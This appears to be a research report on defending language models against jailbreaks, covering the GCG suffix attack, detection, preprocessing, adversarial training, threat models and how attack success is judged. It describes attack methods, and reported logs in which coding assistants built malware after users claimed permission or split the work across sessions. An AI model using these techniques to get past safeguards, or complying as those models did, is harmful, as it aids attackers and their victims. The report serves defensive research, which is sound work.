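# Defending language models against jailbreaks by detection, input preprocessing and adversarial training, compared with robustness in computer vision

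## What a jailbreak is and which defences came from image research

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as bomb-making instructions. Until 2023 people found jailbreaks mostly by manual trial and error. In July of that year researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a reliable way to find them by automatic search. They took the main idea from attacks on image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. Computer-vision researchers had by then spent ten years trying to stop those attacks, with limited success, and it was unclear whether their defences would do better or worse on text. A team at the University of Maryland tested several of these defences on language models that September.

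### How a language model writes and how it learns to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment such as "ing" or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The chatbot's software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

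$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Models learn to predict text by training on huge amounts of it, mostly from the internet. Some of this text is objectionable, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced the automatic search. Developers therefore train the models further. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. After this training, the most probable reply to a harmful request is a short apology and a refusal. The harmful reply has become improbable, but the model may still be able to produce it. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that any training that weakens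 a behaviour without fully removing it will leave the model open to prompts that bring it back.

All of this training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the developers want. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each adjustable number changes slightly. In training, developers keep the data fixed and adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the loss falls. An attacker who has the weights can instead keep them fixed, take the gradient with respect to the input, and change the input until the model does what the attacker wants.

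### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the system's main user and types the prompt. In prompt injection, in the narrower sense of the term, the user is usually the victim. A third party hides instructions in text that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or a product review. When the user asks for a summary, the model carries out the hidden instructions. This is possible because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

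Not everyone uses the terms this way. The software-security organisation OWASP treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, according to SC Media. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) objected to conflating the two in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing", and had already criticised an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy for the same reason. The 2025 edition keeps a category of "direct" prompt injection by the user, so the terms still overlap, and anyone comparing published success rates has to check which attack the researchers ran.

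A filter can try to recognise the forbidden content that a jailbreak aims for, but an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, and be wrong only because of who wrote it. Success rates for prompt injection fell during 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025). Attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (February 2026).

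### Adversarial examples in images

The image attacks go back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a label they had chosen. For a picture $x$, a classifier $f$ and a target label $l$, this is the smallest $r$ such that $f(x+r) = l$. In their best-known demonstration the target was "ostrich", and AlexNet gave every altered picture that label, though each looked the same as the original to a person. The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1.

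Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when the team added so much noise that a person could hardly read them, but a far smaller distortion, chosen by optimisation, reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images, including some networks that the team had trained on entirely separate data.

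A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how cheap the attack could be. Their method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $x$ the picture and $y$ its correct label. For one photograph, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the predicted label. The proposed explanation was the number of pixels. If a classifier behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$, then changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the right direction changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The total change therefore grows with the size of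 the picture, even though the change to each pixel is too small to see.

Many defences followed, and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) sorts most of them into three families.

- **Detection** adds a test that flags altered images. Its record is poor. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors, and Tramèr later gave theoretical reasons to think that a strong detector is about as hard to build as a robust classifier.
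- **Preprocessing** cleans the image before the classifier reads it, for example by having a generative model encode the picture and redraw it, in the hope that the attacker's small changes will not survive. Often these steps only spoiled the gradient that the attacker's search relied on, and attackers who modified the search got through.
- **Adversarial training** generates attacks while the model is still learning and trains it to give the right answer to them. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate of a digit classifier on their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9% this way.

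Adversarial training has held up best, but it takes a lot of computing time, usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and protects only against a narrow class of attacks. For these reasons, according to Zou and colleagues, practitioners almost never use even the best image defences. Vassilev and colleagues still rank adversarial training among the most promising directions, together with two approaches that aim for mathematical guarantees. Their list includes no detectors.

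### The automated suffix attack of 2023

For a long time, this kind of attack was hard to carry out on text. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but there is nothing between one token and the next, so the attacker cannot follow the gradient in small steps. Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to attack a language model by adjusting the continuous numbers that represent tokens inside it, but the adjusted numbers usually didn't match any text that someone could type into a chatbot.

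Their solution, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, uses the gradient only as a guide. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an optimised suffix, a string of tokens at the end. The loss is the negative log probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to the request. Zou and colleagues chose this target because a model that has started to agree will usually continue, and because the same target works for many requests. At each step, the program uses the gradient to shortlist single-token substitutions. It tests a sample from the shortlist on the model, keeps the substitution that lowers the loss most, and repeats. Zou, Wang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of the work, that testing every possible substitution would take too much computation, since Llama, Meta's family of open models, has a vocabulary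 of about 32,000 tokens. In the standard set-up, the search runs for 500 steps and produces a 20-token suffix that mostly looks like gibberish.

One suffix can work on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna, a small open chatbot, and on 84% with a chat version of Llama 2.

They also tried suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. They had found these suffixes by searching on Vicuna alone or on Vicuna and Guanaco together, both open models. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that succeeded.

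| Target model | Request alone | Best 20-token suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column somewhat overstates the attack's success, since it allows several tries per request and, for PaLM 2, counts a success in any of eight sampled answers. The figure for GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and image researchers had long known that attacks carry over well between a model and its imitators. These are 2023 models, and the researchers warned the companies before publishing, so the percentages are a poor guide to any current system. Still, the results established that keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself protect it from an attacker who can develop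 attacks on an open model.

### The design of the Maryland study

Jain and colleagues asked which threat models are realistic for language models, how standard defences perform on text, and how the security of language models differs from that of computer vision. A threat model describes what attackers want, what they know, what they may change and what resources they have.

They took simple representatives of each family, called them baselines, and said they were not trying to invent defences. A poor result for one baseline therefore does not rule out a better defence of the same kind.

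For detection, they used a filter that rejects prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability, a natural defence to try against gibberish. For preprocessing, they tried two methods. In one, ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt before the target model received it. In the other, retokenisation, they split tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Crafting one optimised suffix can take hours even on several graphics processors, so they compromised in adversarial training. They used harmful prompts that people had written during red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to break a model to find its weaknesses.

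The models were small and open. Vicuna, Guanaco, Falcon-Instruct and MPT-Chat have about 7 billion parameters each, and ChatGLM has 6 billion. Jain and colleagues did not run every defence on every model, and for some tests they used LLaMA or Alpaca, also with 7 billion parameters. They optimised their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together, using 20 tokens and 500 steps, as Zou and colleagues did. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on Guanaco, 79% on Vicuna and 70% on Falcon, but only 12% on MPT and 4% on ChatGLM. The informative comparisons come from the first three models, because the attack rarely succeeded on MPT and ChatGLM even without a defence.

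The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues built for their own attack. It has 500 harmful instructions, on topics such as cybercrime, threats and misinformation, and a separate set of 500 harmful strings for a stricter test, in which the model must reproduce a string exactly. Jain and colleagues used the instructions and applied a crude rule that counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

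AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, was used to measure how much each defence worsens answers for ordinary users. A strong language model judges each answer against one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Vicuna wins about 54% without a defence, and any drop from there after adding one is counted as the loss in answer quality caused by that defence.

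They also tested the filter and both preprocessing methods against an attack that takes the defence into account. They did not test the defences against jailbreaks that people write by hand in fluent prose. This gap matters most for the improbability filter, which works because optimised suffixes read like nonsense.

### The order of a defender's decisions

Anyone building a defence against jailbreaks first has to specify what the attacker knows and what resources they have, since a filter that stops a stranger may not stop someone who can study it. Next, they have to choose how to measure the defence's effects on ordinary users as well as attackers, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. They can then choose what to build. The main options are to filter out improbable text, to train classifiers on prompts, answers or the model's internal activations,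 to rewrite the prompt, and to train the model itself on attacks.

Any defence must then be tested against an attacker who adapts to it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history in this field of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Defences that pass can be combined in a layered system, an approach that the International AI Safety Report calls defence-in-depth and that developers now widely use. How far to trust the record from images depends on how each of these defences has performed on text, so this report considers that question last.

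## Stating what the attacker knows and can spend

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, access, permitted changes and budget. NIST (2025) similarly organises its taxonomy of attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Image researchers agreed early on how to specify these things, but some of their choices make little sense for a chatbot.

### Goal and access

"Forbidden content" is too vague a goal to test against. An attacker who wants one answer can tailor a prompt to that question, but an attacker planning a long project gains more from a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The attacker may also want the model to take an action. Jain and colleagues give the example of an attacker who manipulates a poorly designed customer-service chatbot into paying a refund or revealing protected information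 about a user.

Researchers describe an attacker's access as white-box, black-box or gray-box. A white-box attacker has full access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes in this the model's architecture, weights and internal states, and the ability to compute any gradient. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be just the text or may include the model's score for every possible token. A gray-box attacker sees some parts of the system but not certain key parts, such as the weights or the filter. The suffix search of 2023 computes gradients, so it needs white-box access to some model, but not necessarily the one under attack.

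The chat interface also restricts access. Under a typical threat model for a chatbot, the attacker cannot write the first words of the model's answer, remove the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or change the format that marks who is speaking. If a product lets its users do any of these things, its developers have to plan for a stronger attacker.

### Norm bounds and why text has none

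In image research, the usual limit on the attacker is an $\ell_p$-norm bound. It caps the size of the change $r$ that the attacker adds to the picture:

$$\|r\|_p = \left(\sum_i |r_i|^p\right)^{1/p} \le \epsilon$$

Here $r_i$ is the change to pixel $i$. With $p=1$ the norm adds up all the changes, with $p=2$ it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and as $p$ grows towards infinity it becomes the largest change to any single pixel. Take a picture with four pixels and two possible attacks on it:

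| Change to the four pixels | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.03, 0, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.01 allows the faint change to all four pixels but not the stronger change to one. An $\ell_1$ bound of 0.03 allows only the stronger change.

A small bound on the change keeps the altered picture looking normal to a person, and a shared bound let researchers compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. But real attackers don't have to stay within the bound. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker facing a classifier trained to resist small $\ell_p$ changes can switch to another kind of alteration.

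The reason for the bound doesn't apply to a chatbot. Nobody inspects the prompt before the model reads it, so the attacker gains little by making the attack invisible. They can add as much text as the model's context window holds, which is usually far more than they need.

### Computation as the budget

Jain and colleagues proposed to limit computation instead, by capping the number of times the attacker may run the model. Their own experiments allowed 513,000 model evaluations spread over two models. They give only the total, but it follows from the settings of the suffix search. At each of 500 steps, the program tests 512 candidate suffixes on both models, and it computes one gradient per model to draw up the shortlist:

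$$500 \times 512 \times 2 + 500 \times 2 = 513{,}000$$

Testing candidates accounts for nearly all of this. The total is for a search on a single harmful request. A program searching for one suffix that works on 25 requests needs many more evaluations, because it must score each candidate on every request added so far.

An attack on an image classifier needs only one to five gradient computations. The text attack therefore takes roughly 100,000 to 500,000 times as many computations, in line with the "5-6 orders of magnitude" that Jain and colleagues state. The comparison is rough because a gradient takes about three times as much computation as a plain evaluation, and counting evaluations ignores the size of the model.

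A defence that multiplies the computation needed for an image attack by ten achieves almost nothing, since the attack needed so little to begin with. The same increase may deter an attacker whose attack already takes hours on several graphics processors. Jain and colleagues add that a cap on computation also discourages very long suffixes. Each added token multiplies the combinations to search, so a longer suffix may do no better with a fixed number of trials, whereas a looser norm bound gives an image attacker more room without extra computation.

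Model evaluations don't measure human effort, however. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests against GPT-3.5, one of the researchers reworded those requests by hand, taking at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them through. That work took almost no model evaluations, so a limit on an attacker's resources needs to cover people's time and skill as well.

### Whether the attacker knows the defence

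Jain and colleagues treat white-box robustness as an aspiration and recommend that defenders focus on gray-box robustness. OpenAI keeps the weights of ChatGPT secret, and a company can also keep its filters secret. White-box access is mostly limited to open models, where a jailbreak matters less because many of them have no safety training to get around, and anyone who holds the weights of the others can train the refusals away. Jain and colleagues also note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret parameters, although researchers have paid little attention to gray-box defences.

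Keeping a model's weights secret protects it only partly, since the suffixes that Zou and colleagues found on open models also worked on several commercial ones. But success against the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, probably because the suffix had become too closely fitted to the open models. An attacker who lacks the weights therefore can't count on more computation to raise the success rate.

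Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard by assuming that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. Security researchers have made this assumption since the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it takes more computation than current technology can deliver. They say a defence should not be considered secure in this sense if a cluster of graphics processors can get past it in 24 hours.

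They also measured how much secrecy helped MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action in both runs. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of this design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

Jain and colleagues ask how much a defence increases the resources needed by the attackers a company is likely to face. Nasr and colleagues instead ask whether a defence works at all, and say they are not studying how hard it is to break. A filter that takes a computing cluster a day to break fails Nasr and colleagues' test, but it may still stop most people who would misuse a chatbot. They acknowledge that detectors can block unsophisticated attackers.

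Readers may mistake a defence that takes too many resources to attack for one that is secure. In image research, nobody had yet broken a preprocessing defence by Nie and colleagues in 2023, a year after its publication, but later analyses hinted that it was insecure and only required too many resources to attack. Those requirements can fall, and once someone finds a jailbreak, others can copy it from a website and use it until the developer blocks it. It therefore seems prudent to assume that attackers will learn the design, and to treat secret weights as modest extra protection. Anyone who claims that a defence takes many resources to break should state how many.

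### A threat model based on fluency and computation

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tried to give text research a common standard like the norm bound in computer vision. They limited how far a prompt could depart from text people normally write, and reported the total computation each attack used.

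An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens, and they use pairs, or bigrams. From about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and program code, they counted how often each token follows each other token. If $C$ stands for these counts, the probability of token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, it is

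$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

If every token in the window had a probability of 1 in 100 given the one before it, the perplexity would be 100. The threat model allows a prompt only if the perplexity of every eight-token window stays below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of windows of real text meet. Longer n-grams separated attacks from normal text less well because many harmless sequences never occur in the data.

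The measure is only a table of counts, so it is the same whichever model is under attack. A language model's own perplexity scores differ from one model to the next, and an attacker might fool the neural network that produces them.

Boreiko and colleagues measure the attacker's budget in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They estimate that running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token. By this estimate, a 100-token prompt on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ operations, and the 513,000 evaluations of Jain and colleagues take roughly $7 \times 10^{17}$. The count includes any helper models the attack uses. Earlier papers reported different measures, including queries, running time, prompt length and fluency, which made their attacks hard to compare.

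They then ran five published attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. Each attack ran once without the limit and once in an adapted version that discards any candidate over the limit. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Attack | How it works | Without the limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Changes suffix tokens at random, inside a prepared template | 89 | 82 |
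| GCG | Changes suffix tokens with the help of gradients | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN | Recombines and rewrites ready-made prompts | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | Has a second language model rewrite the request | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | Adds tokens sampled from a language model | 10 | 10 |

The same limit, used as a filter against the unadapted attacks, cut the success rate of PRS to 0% on every model and that of GCG to 3% or less. Once adapted, both recovered most of their success and did better than the three attacks designed to produce fluent text. Testing only the unadapted versions would therefore have overstated the filter's protection and understated the threat from PRS and GCG relative to the other attacks. Models also differed under the same conditions. Adapted PRS succeeded 45% of the time on Gemma-7b and 63% on Llama2-7b, but at least 80% of the time on the other eight, including newer Llama models.

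In one of their comparisons, on Llama2-7b with 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter. Its success rate fell to 62% with either the bigram filter or a filter that used Llama2's own perplexity. But the median attack took $5.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations with the bigram filter and $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ with the other, about 4.5 times as many. By Jain and colleagues' reasoning, the second filter is the better defence because it makes the attacker use more computation. Boreiko and colleagues think it creates a false sense of security, because a researcher with a fixed compute budget may exhaust it and conclude that the model is robust.

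Papers can report both numbers instead of choosing one. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for this because the success rate alone can hide differences in effort. If attackers eventually break two models every time, both score 100%, even if one took ten times the effort. The paper proposes tracking an attack's cumulative FLOPs within a fixed number of queries.

The bigram threat model has some gaps. A jailbreak copied from the internet counts as zero FLOPs, and PRS, the strongest attack in the comparison, starts from a template and a suffix whose creation isn't counted in the total. "Normal text" also means mainly English text. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests, the filter rejected 29% of the German versions, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish, against 0.3% of the English originals. The threat model also covers only one message and one reply, while real attackers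 can hold long conversations.

### What recovered logs show about real attackers

Evidence about those attackers comes from *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's security research group, Talos. Talos studied prompt logs and related files from machines running AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The users had written malware, run fraud schemes and searched for software vulnerabilities.

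Talos found that users most often claimed to have permission or to own the target, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Other users described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws. Some divided a project among many sessions and files so that no single request looked like an attack. One group gave more than a dozen AI agents a narrow task each, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

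Refusals often came too late or only sent the user elsewhere. One person, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs, had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected only after delivering the basic version. Another person met refusals while looking for weaknesses in Telegram apps and switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. A stronger defence on the first model would not have prevented that. Safeguards worked better in other logs, where models asked for proof of authorisation and one declined to run an exploit against a live website.

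According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some hackers appeared to be using compromised company accounts and access tokens instead of paying. A defender who estimates an attacker's budget from the list price of a query may therefore underestimate it.

The sample is biased because Talos could study only people who had exposed their files by mistake. More careful attackers may use methods that don't appear in the logs. The logs also come from hacking and fraud, where professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons, and Talos could not always tell these professionals from attackers. Claims of permission deserve less trust when someone asks for help with a biological weapon.

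Even so, the logs suggest that a realistic threat model should include whole conversations, files, saved instructions and separate sessions, as well as single prompts. The logs are not a good reason to leave out automated search. People don't need automated search if they can get what they want by claiming to have permission, but some may turn to it once that stops working.

The table below lists the parts of a threat model as questions. The example answers are for an imaginary coding assistant that anyone can sign up for, and the last column is for the reader's own system.

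| Part | Question | Example: public coding assistant | Your system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What content or action counts as success, and for how many kinds of request? | Working malware, or a break-in at someone else's server | |
| Access to the model | Does the attacker have the weights, token scores or only text? | Only text, but similar open models are available to practise on | |
| Knowledge of the defence | Which parts does the attacker know? | The full design, but not the filter's weights | |
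| Permitted changes | Can the attacker use one message, a conversation, files or saved instructions? Must the text be fluent? | All of these, over many sessions, with any text | |
| Computation | How many model evaluations or FLOPs can the attacker afford? | At least 513,000 evaluations per request | |
| Attempts | How many queries and accounts can the attacker use? | Thousands of queries, some through stolen accounts | |
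| Human effort | How skilled is the attacker, and how long will they try? | A skilled programmer, for several days | |
| Alternatives | What can the attacker use if this system refuses? | An uncensored open model, for the easier tasks | |

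## Measuring attack success and the cost to ordinary users

An attack success rate depends on who or what judges success. Experiments produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a program judge them, and the choice of program can change the result greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and sent them to three small open models. The measured success rate was 96.0% when they scored answers by matching refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a rubric.

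### Matching refusal phrases

Phrase matching, the rule Jain and colleagues used, takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but an answer can avoid every refusal phrase on the list and still be useless. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 answers from Vicuna to the translated requests, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured this error. They became suspicious when they tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4 did answer, but mostly with vacuous or incoherent text. They then paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Phrase matching gave scores 0.484 higher than the human ratings on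 average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human ratings, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two rankings.

Phrase matching can also score an answer too low, for example when a model apologises and then helps anyway. It must have done so for some answers, because its average error, ignoring sign, was 0.580, which is larger than its average overestimate.

### Language models as judges

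A judge model classifies the answer to a request as harmful or harmless. It can be a classifier trained for the task or an ordinary chat model given written instructions. Precision is the share of the answers it flags as harmful that people also label harmful, and recall is the share of all harmful answers that it flags. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 596 answers.

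| Judge | Type | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Trained classifier | 83.5 | 97.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Chat model | 81.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chat model | 94.0 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chat model | 88.9 | 5.9 |

The trained classifier labels too many answers harmful, which makes attacks look stronger than they are. The chat models miss harmful answers, and a developer who relied on Qwen2.5-3B could believe that almost any defence worked. The comparison probably favours the classifier, because the answers come from the set its developers used to validate it. The chat models were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions.

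Judges do worse on the strange answers that attacks produce. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 such answers and found that four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. They included only answers that another judge had classified as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result applies to these contested cases, and judges are much more accurate over all answers. They also told their labellers to count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Souly and colleagues would give many of those answers a low score, so even two sets of human labels may not measure the same thing.

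An attack that samples many answers gives the judge many chances to mistake a failure for a success. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, such an attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. For example, a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 50% give a corrected rate of 40%. The correction can't restore successes that the judge missed, so it makes little sense for a judge with low recall.

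Judge errors would matter less if they were the same for every system, but they aren't. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what follows. If an attack truly succeeds on a share $\alpha$ of requests, the judge will on average report

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the judge's recall and FPR is the share of harmless answers it calls harmful. In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. It nevertheless reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

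In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran two popular judges on 5.27 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models, even though those models all derived from Mistral 7B.

Nasr and colleagues add that a judge is a machine-learning model, so adversarial examples can fool it. An automated attack that optimizes the judge's score may end up exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of getting harmful content. They therefore checked all their attacks by hand. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking at least about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence, which seems like little work given the size of these errors.

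### Rubrics that score the content

A rubric breaks the decision into parts. In StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built, a judge model first decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no). It then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is, and the program converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

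A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but offers nothing specific or convincing. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores $(0.75+0.5)/2 = 0.625$. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, the scores averaged 0.012 above the human ratings, with an average error of 0.077. The HarmBench classifier did nearly as well on the same answers, with an average error of 0.090.

This accuracy may not carry over to another judge model. Nguyen and colleagues gave StrongREJECT's instructions to Qwen3-30B and did not check its judgments against human labels. Their 2.7% is probably much closer to the true rate than 96.0%, but nobody has measured how close.

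A convincing answer may also be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that hired labellers and language models may lack the expertise to judge a bomb design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses a more detailed rubric for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes a list of criteria for each question, and several further model calls check which criteria an answer meets. The answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

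This ties the score to what the attacker could have learned without the defence. The threshold of one half is still a convention. An answer that meets nine criteria counts as a failed attack, although it might help someone who already knows the rest, and an answer that meets twelve counts as a success even if it lacks the essential step.

### Loss of capability under attack

Some jailbreaks make the model worse at its task. If an attacker hides a request in a code or a riddle, the model has to decode the request as well as answer it. Few people can judge whether instructions for making a weapon are correct, so researchers measure the drop in performance on questions with known answers.

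Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o using harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse, and on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, using harmful requests. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of the answers. This explains much of why phrase matching overestimates attack success, since it scores any response without a refusal as a success, however poor the answer.

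Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, broke the refusals with eight known jailbreaks, and compared the answers with those of the original model. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures the share of its accuracy that a model loses when it is jailbroken. It calculates accuracy under attack only over the questions that the model answers, so that refusals don't count as lost ability. The loss reached 92% for one attack on mathematics questions and was close to zero for other attacks, including some with similar success rates.

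Cunningham and colleagues ran such a test on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. Under two attacks that split up the request and obfuscate the answer, it scored 32.3% and 49%, a tax of 56% and 34%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the more damaging attack left little of the model's ability.

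The two results average about 41%, but attackers can choose whichever attack preserves the most ability. The gap between 32.3% and 49% shows that the loss of ability from getting past the safeguards varies between attacks. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably develop new attacks that reduce ability less.

Later work from Anthropic supports them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% with maximum thinking. The most effective automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. Losses were larger on questions that require reasoning. Across all the models, they averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology set that mostly tests recall. A preliminary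 experiment on a longer task, in which the model acted as an agent, found an average loss of 40%, so jailbreaks may still reduce performance on complex projects.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to release. That seems right, because the tax shrinks as models improve and is smallest for the attackers who matter most.

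### Why success rates from different papers are not comparable

Most papers count a request as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

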